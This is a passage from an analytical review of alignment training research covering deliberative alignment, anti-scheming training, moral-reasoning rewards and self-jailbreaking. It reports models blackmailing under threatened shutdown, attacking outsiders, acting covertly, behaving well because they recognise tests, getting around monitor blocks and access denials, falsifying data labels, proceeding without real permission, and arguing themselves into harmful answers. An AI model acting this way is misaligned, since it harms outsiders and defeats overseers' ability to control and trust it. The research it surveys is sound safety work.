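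The same concern applies to Anthropic's experiments. A model trained on thousands of documents about how AI ought to behave may recognise a threatened shutdown and a convenient secret as signs of a test, and behave well for that reason. Kutasov and colleagues used models pretrained before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, which rules out the possibility that the models remembered it. But a model can recognise that a situation looks staged without having seen that particular test. A useful control would train another model on documents about AI that behaves badly. If blackmail fell nearly as much, the reasons in Anthropic's documents could not explain most of the improvement.

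Training models on how they ought to behave could also teach them to display the desired traits without having them. In a forum discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one reader argued that a model should learn its specification before it has any concept of itself. Otherwise it might conclude that its developers want certain traits and display them only for the time being. The researchers replied that their method normally starts from a base model, which has not yet learned which assistant it will become. For the misconduct tests, however, they started from models already trained as assistants, to see whether the method could improve models already in use. The reader's concern therefore applies to the large drops in misconduct but not to the cheese experiment. The researchers also granted that a capable model might later recognize some of its training documents as artificial, and suggested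 making them more realistic and varied.

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet explained in detail why any of these methods works, and warn that this limits how well anyone can predict the methods' effects in new settings. They had applied the methods to every Claude model released from Opus 4.5 until May 2026, when they published their results, and they described the process as standard. Mythos 5 probably went through similar training, but if so, the training did not stop it from attacking strangers two months after that publication.

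## Training models to reason about rules and values

OpenAI's deliberative alignment directly trains the reasoning that comes before an answer, which Anthropic's advice conversations do not. It teaches a model to recall the relevant part of a specification in its chain of thought and apply it to the request. A model that learned this well could handle requests unlike any of its training examples, because it would know the rule and not just the usual response. But a model could also learn to quote the rules without using them to choose its answer.

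### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) blames the failures of earlier safety training partly on models having to respond instantly. They also had to guess the standard behind a large set of labelled answers, because developers used the specification to produce the labels but never showed it to the model. The new method starts with a reasoning model that OpenAI has trained to be helpful, without any safety data. Training then has four steps:

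1. The developer gives the model a request together with the relevant part of the specification. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the rules, and then an answer.
2. A second model, which can also see the specification, scores the results, and the developer discards the poor ones.
3. The developer deletes the specification from the remaining examples and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answer from the request alone.
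4. The model answers more requests, and the scoring model rewards good responses.

If x is the request, S the specification, c the chain of thought and r the answer, the examples come from P(c, r | x, S), but the third step maximises

Σ log P(c, r | x; Θ)

The prompt no longer includes the specification S, so the model has to rely on what its weights Θ encode. It learns the rules and how to use them from the same examples, whereas Li and colleagues first taught the content of the specification in separate documents.

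In an example from OpenAI, a user asks in a letter-substitution cipher how to take payments that the police cannot trace. The o1 model decodes the message, recalls the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses. A reflex triggered by alarming words in the prompt would have missed the encoded request. But decoding it put those words in o1's chain of thought, where they could have triggered a reflex.

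OpenAI reported in December 2024 that o1 resisted such tricks better than GPT-4o and leading models from other companies, refused fewer harmless requests, and generalised strongly to unfamiliar safety scenarios. Improving on both harmful and harmless requests suggests that o1 was better at telling them apart, not just more willing to refuse. But o1 differed from the other models in many ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of learning the specification.

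OpenAI has since become more guarded. Its 2025 documentation for GPT-5 still credited reasoning with helping models follow OpenAI's policies. In March 2026, the company wrote that techniques like deliberative alignment help but are "not a complete solution".

### Learning the form of the reasoning

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tested a version of deliberative alignment by training six small open models on safety reasoning generated by seven other models. They then gave the trained models harmful requests and sampled eight answers to each request.

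The students still gave harmful answers, often after reasoning in the new way they had learned. For many of the requests that a student failed on one attempt, more than half of its eight answers to the same request were safe. Its decision therefore depended partly on chance, which suggests that the rule did not determine the answer.

Pathmanathan and Huang attribute the harmful answers to behaviour the student kept from before this training, because its internal state differed less from the original model's after a harmful answer than after a safe one. Choosing the answer, out of eight, with the largest difference reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average, depending on the test. However, the training had mostly changed how the students handled harmful requests, so we would expect safe answers to differ more from the original model whatever caused the harmful ones. The selection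 method also reduced performance by 7.6% on school mathematics and 11.4% on general knowledge.

These results may understate what OpenAI's method can do. The student models imitated reasoning by other models, some of them much larger, while OpenAI's model learns from its own reasoning.

### Training against covert actions

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), working at Apollo Research and OpenAI, applied deliberative alignment to the harder problem of scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals the developer did not intend, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They used covert actions (such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test) as a measurable stand-in. Their specification required the model not to act covertly or deceive strategically, to share its reasoning and intentions, and to turn to a human if it could not continue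 without breaking these principles.

The researchers tested the trained models in 26 evaluations unlike the training scenarios. In one, the model could discover that its developers would not deploy it if it did too well on a chemistry test. Across the evaluations, the training reduced covert actions by OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. It also largely stopped models from pursuing a hidden goal that they had been trained to pursue beforehand, though further probing still uncovered misconduct.

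The models' chains of thought often mentioned that the task might be an alignment test. To see whether this affected their behaviour, the researchers altered the reasoning so that the model either recognised the test or did not. Covert actions became rarer when the model recognised the test and more common when it did not. Some of the fall from 13% to 0.4% may therefore come from evaluation awareness, but the experiment does not show how much.

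OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company teaches Astra the Model Spec through many varied examples of its principles in use, to develop judgment that carries over to new situations. OpenAI built some of its tests only after the training had finished. In one, a monitor blocks an action and tells the model not to try anything similar. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the block in 5% of runs, and Astra in none. In another, where the model meets an obstacle such as an access-denied message, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.

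Astra may still have recognised these situations as tests. Apollo found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much it reasoned, and concluded that low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence about its alignment. OpenAI also made many other changes between the two models, so the improvement cannot be credited to reasoning about the Model Spec alone.

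One of Apollo's results suggests that reasons affect what Astra does. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause, it falsified none in 20,000 runs, compared with about 34 expected at the original rate. The explanation might have changed how Astra weighed the action, or worked as a warning that somebody cared about the labels. Testing a prompt with an equally long warning but no explanation would help separate these possibilities.

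### Rewarding an ethical framework

OpenAI's method teaches one company's rules. In *MoralReason*, An and Du (2026) tried to teach a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to reason within a chosen ethical framework. They took 680 dilemmas on which people had disagreed, each with two possible actions, and had Claude Sonnet 4 work out which action a utilitarian, a deontologist and a virtue ethicist would choose. A virtue ethicist judges an action by what it would show about the person's character. In a dilemma about whether to kill a wounded enemy who will soon be able to fight again, Claude answered that the utilitarian would kill him and the other two would refuse.

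For each framework, An and Du trained a copy of the model with rewards. The copy received 3 points for choosing the action the framework supported, lost 1 for choosing the other action and lost 3 for an unclear answer. It also received 0.3 points for each of the framework's keywords in its reasoning, up to 2 points. An and Du trained the copies on 119 dilemmas where the frameworks supported different actions and tested them on 50 others.

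The main result is a gain of 0.757 for utilitarianism and 0.450 for deontology, but these figures do not mean that the model chose correctly 75.7 or 45 percentage points more often. An and Du first calculated a raw score s for each framework, which is roughly the share of cases where the model chose the action it favours. They then compared the three scores with a softmax function:

score for f = exp(s_f / τ) / Σ_g exp(s_g / τ)

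The sum covers all three frameworks, and a smaller τ exaggerates the differences between them. Suppose a model chooses the utilitarian action in 80% of cases and the action favoured by each of the other frameworks in 40%. These shares can add up to more than 100% because two frameworks often favour the same action. With τ = 1, the utilitarian score is 0.43. With τ = 0.1, the same choices give 0.96. The reported rise from 0.207 to 0.964 therefore shows a clear shift towards utilitarian choices relative to the others, but greatly exaggerates its size.

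The reported gains are also optimistic because An and Du took the best score each model reached during training, measured on the test dilemmas. The deontological model peaked halfway through and then got worse. Training in virtue ethics only lowered the virtue ethics score. An and Du suggest that the base model already favoured virtue ethics too strongly to improve, but its score of 0.586 left plenty of room for improvement.

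The model may not have learned utilitarian reasoning. The first action in each dilemma fits deontology in 74.7% of cases and utilitarianism in 58.5%. Because the two frameworks disagree on few dilemmas, these figures imply that when they do disagree, the utilitarian action is listed second roughly four times in five or more. A model that had learned to choose the second action would therefore look strongly utilitarian, and so might one that had learned to choose whichever action breaks a rule. Reversing the order of the actions would test the first possibility, and using dilemmas in which breaking the rule does more harm than good would test the second.

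An and Du call the 50 test dilemmas out-of-distribution because none appeared in training. But they come from the same collection as the training dilemmas, have the same two-option format and were labelled by the same model. The test is therefore a reasonable check for memorisation, but only weak evidence of how well a model handles unfamiliar situations.

Leaving out a whole subject is a more demanding test of whether training generalises. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) ran this test in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. To a model's ordinary reinforcement learning, they added a small amount of conversation data that rewarded traits such as honesty, openness to correction and concern for human welfare. On 44 of 53 benchmarks, the model outperformed one that had the same amount of training without these conversations. Conversations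 only about health also improved the model's results on tests of deception and of cheating to earn rewards, and conversations that excluded health and science improved its answers about health.

That is much better evidence of generalisation than the 50 dilemmas. The benchmarks overlap in what they measure, so they are not 44 separate confirmations, but the transfer between subjects is impressive. The researchers did not compare rewarding good reasoning with rewarding good conduct alone, so the results do not show whether the model became more honest through deliberation or through better habits.

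### Finding the error before correcting it

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, tried to train models not to respond to surface cues. They point out that a model may object to an openly violent remark about immigrants but accept "let's donate a boat for them to go home", although both express hostility to the same people. A model makes the same mistake when it forwards the medical note because the word "medical" is missing.

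In their method, the model answers a fixed series of questions about a reply. For implied hostility, it identifies the actions the reply mentions or implies, predicts their consequences, names the moral concern involved, such as care or loyalty, and judges whether the reply respects it. It then uses that diagnosis to revise the reply. For openly abusive language, it only has to find and remove the offensive words. DeepSeek wrote the example reasoning, and the researchers trained three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on it.

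One of their tests contained 420 replies from other models that users had tricked into helping with something harmful. These replies differed from the training data, which consisted of everyday moral conversations and abusive text. The table shows the share of replies that each model made harmless, as judged by GPT.

| Training | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrections without reasoning | 60.5% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
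| Corrections with ordinary chains of thought | 66.2% | 70.2% | 76.6% |
| Corrections with both kinds of diagnosis | 90.0% | 90.5% | 94.4% |

The two larger models did worse when trained on ordinary chains of thought than when trained without reasoning, so what the models learned to reason about mattered more than whether they reasoned. The diagnosis helped the smallest model a lot, but Llama 3B gained only two percentage points over training without reasoning.

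Chen and colleagues also tested whether the correction depended on the diagnosis, since a good score alone cannot show this. They replaced the harmful actions or words that Llama 3B had identified with random alternatives. The revised replies then stayed closer to the original harmful content, with similarity rising from 0.660 to 0.715 for implied harm and from 0.781 to 0.863 for open abuse.

The written diagnosis influenced the correction, though perhaps only because a random diagnosis confused the model. A plausible but mistaken diagnosis would be a more informative test. If the model then removed an innocent remark and left the hostile one, that would show it was using the content of the diagnosis. Naming the moral concern seems to have mattered less. Giving the model the correct concern instead of its own guess raised its accuracy in judging replies only from 65.6% to 67.6%.

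### How training in mathematics can weaken refusals

Training a model to reason better does not necessarily make it behave better. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, studied open models before and after training in reasoning about subjects such as mathematics and programming. Before this training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests. Afterwards, the rates ranged from 60% to 95%, although the training data had nothing to do with harmful requests. When asked to classify the same requests, the trained models still labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe.

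The researchers named the problem after jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards, because here the model tricks itself. When asked for a plan to steal customers' card details, one model reasoned that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences, although the user had not said so. Such arguments appeared in 20% to 60% of the harmful answers. The models assumed facts that would let them continue, as Mythos 5 did when it decided that its targets were simulated.

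The arguments were probably not the whole cause. In one model, the internal signal for compliance was already much higher at the end of the request, before any reasoning, and many harmful answers contained no such argument. But the arguments did have some effect. As the model wrote them, its internal signal for harm weakened, and when the researchers strengthened that signal again, refusals returned. The training may have made the model inclined to comply, and the arguments may then have weakened its remaining tendency to refuse.

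*When Thinking Backfires* (2025) calls the wider effect reasoning-induced misalignment and attributes it to groups of neurons that contribute to both mathematics and safety. More recent evidence suggests that the effect depends heavily on the model. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reproduced it in the 3-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight versions of Qwen2.5, where harmful answers rose from 10% to 20% and from 13% to 25%, respectively. They did not reproduce it in a 14-billion-weight version, in two models from other companies, or with a different set of mathematics problems. Some of these cases did not qualify because the model got worse at reasoning, and their definition requires reasoning ability to survive the training.

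Zhu and colleagues also found that, after training, a probe could still tell harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly, while a probe for the model's decision did no better than always guessing the more common outcome. They conclude that the models no longer act on what they recognise. That conclusion is too strong, since even the worse model avoided fulfilling about three-quarters of the harmful requests.

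### When rewards leave refusals alone

The kind of training may also matter. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied models that learned mathematics or programming from rewards for correct answers instead of by imitating written solutions. On five collections of harmful requests, these models stayed as safe as before or became safer.

Cho and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. They treat a response as following one of several paths r, such as refusing or complying. Training with rewards, while keeping the model close to its starting point, changes the probability of each path to

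p*(r | x) = p(r | x) exp(g(r) / β) / Z

where p is the original probability, g(r) is the chance that the path earns a reward, β controls how strongly training holds the model back, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time. If refusing and complying are equally likely to earn a reward, nothing changes. If complying is 0.2 more likely to earn one and β is 0.1, its weight grows by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the model now complies 45% of the time.

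The result depends on whether the rewards are related to safety. For a mathematics problem, refusing never earns a reward, so training teaches the model to comply. The formula treats each request separately, but a real network uses the same weights for all requests, so what it learns from algebra could carry over to requests it should refuse. The evidence conflicts here too, because Yong and Bach found self-jailbreaking in models trained only with rewards. It is premature to call reward training safe until someone compares both methods on the same models and requests.

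### Repairing the damage

The simplest remedy is to include some reasoning about safety in the training data. Yong and Bach added just 50 examples of such reasoning to one model's training, and it then refused over 95% of harmful requests while keeping its reasoning ability. Fifty examples seem unlikely to teach a model what is harmful, so they probably restored a connection between recognising harm and refusing. The refusal rate does not show whether the model also began to refuse harmless requests.

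Zhu and colleagues penalise movement along a model's refusal direction during mathematics training. This restored safety in both Qwen models that had lost it, without lowering their reasoning scores. The method seems best suited to preserving whatever disposition the model already had, good or bad.

Safety training can also damage reasoning, an effect researchers call the safety tax. *SAVeR² (2026)* defines it as the drop in reasoning performance relative to the model before safety training. Its remedy first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects moderately difficult examples and rewards results that can be checked. *ThinkSafe* steers a model towards refusal so that it learns from its own safety reasoning instead of copying a larger model's. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that the problem lies in how the reasoning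 is organised, and changes that structure with 1,000 examples and no reinforcement learning.

### When citing rules becomes a habit

A model rewarded for reasoning about rules may learn a routine of naming a rule, writing a sentence about it and giving the usual answer. *MoralReason* comes close to rewarding this routine directly, because it gives the maximum bonus for seven keywords, whether or not the concepts fit the dilemma.

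AISI's simulated attacks on outsiders provide an example from a frontier model. According to OpenAI, Astra considered the limits of its task in every run of a subset chosen as likely to produce violations, yet often went beyond them. It tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of runs, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages, sometimes after recognising that they were automated. This could mean that asking was an empty routine, but the runs do not prove it, because Astra also often suspected that the environment was simulated, which may have made permission seem unimportant.

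Routines are not always bad. Chen and colleagues taught a fixed set of questions whose answers can vary, and a model that always checks who could get hurt may catch things that a less methodical model would miss. The routine is harmful only if the answers stop affecting what the model does.

Outcome devaluation suggests a test in which the experimenter changes a rule instead of the value of a food. Suppose a company has trained its email model to follow a written rule to ask before sending files to anyone outside the company. The experimenter, with the company's authority, changes the rule and explains why. The rule should be minor, because a model ought to be suspicious when told that an important safeguard no longer applies.

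| Change to the written rules | A model that deliberates | A model with a fixed routine |
|---|---|---|
| None | Asks before sending | Asks before sending |
| The company renumbers the rules | Asks before sending | Asks before sending |
| The company withdraws the rule because a colleague now checks every file | Sends the file | Cites the old rule and asks |
| The company adds an unfamiliar rule against sending drafts, because clients have mistaken them for final versions | Sends final versions but not drafts | Asks about both, then sends either |

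The experimenter should also check that the model noticed the change by asking it to state the current rules. Running the test with thinking mode on and off would show whether the written reasoning helps the model apply the change or only lets it repeat the old rule. The experimenter could test whether the model understands the reason for the rule against drafts by leaving the rule in place and having a client ask for a draft by name. The rule's wording still forbids sending it, but there is no longer a risk of confusion, so a thoughtful model would at least point this out and ask the company what to do.
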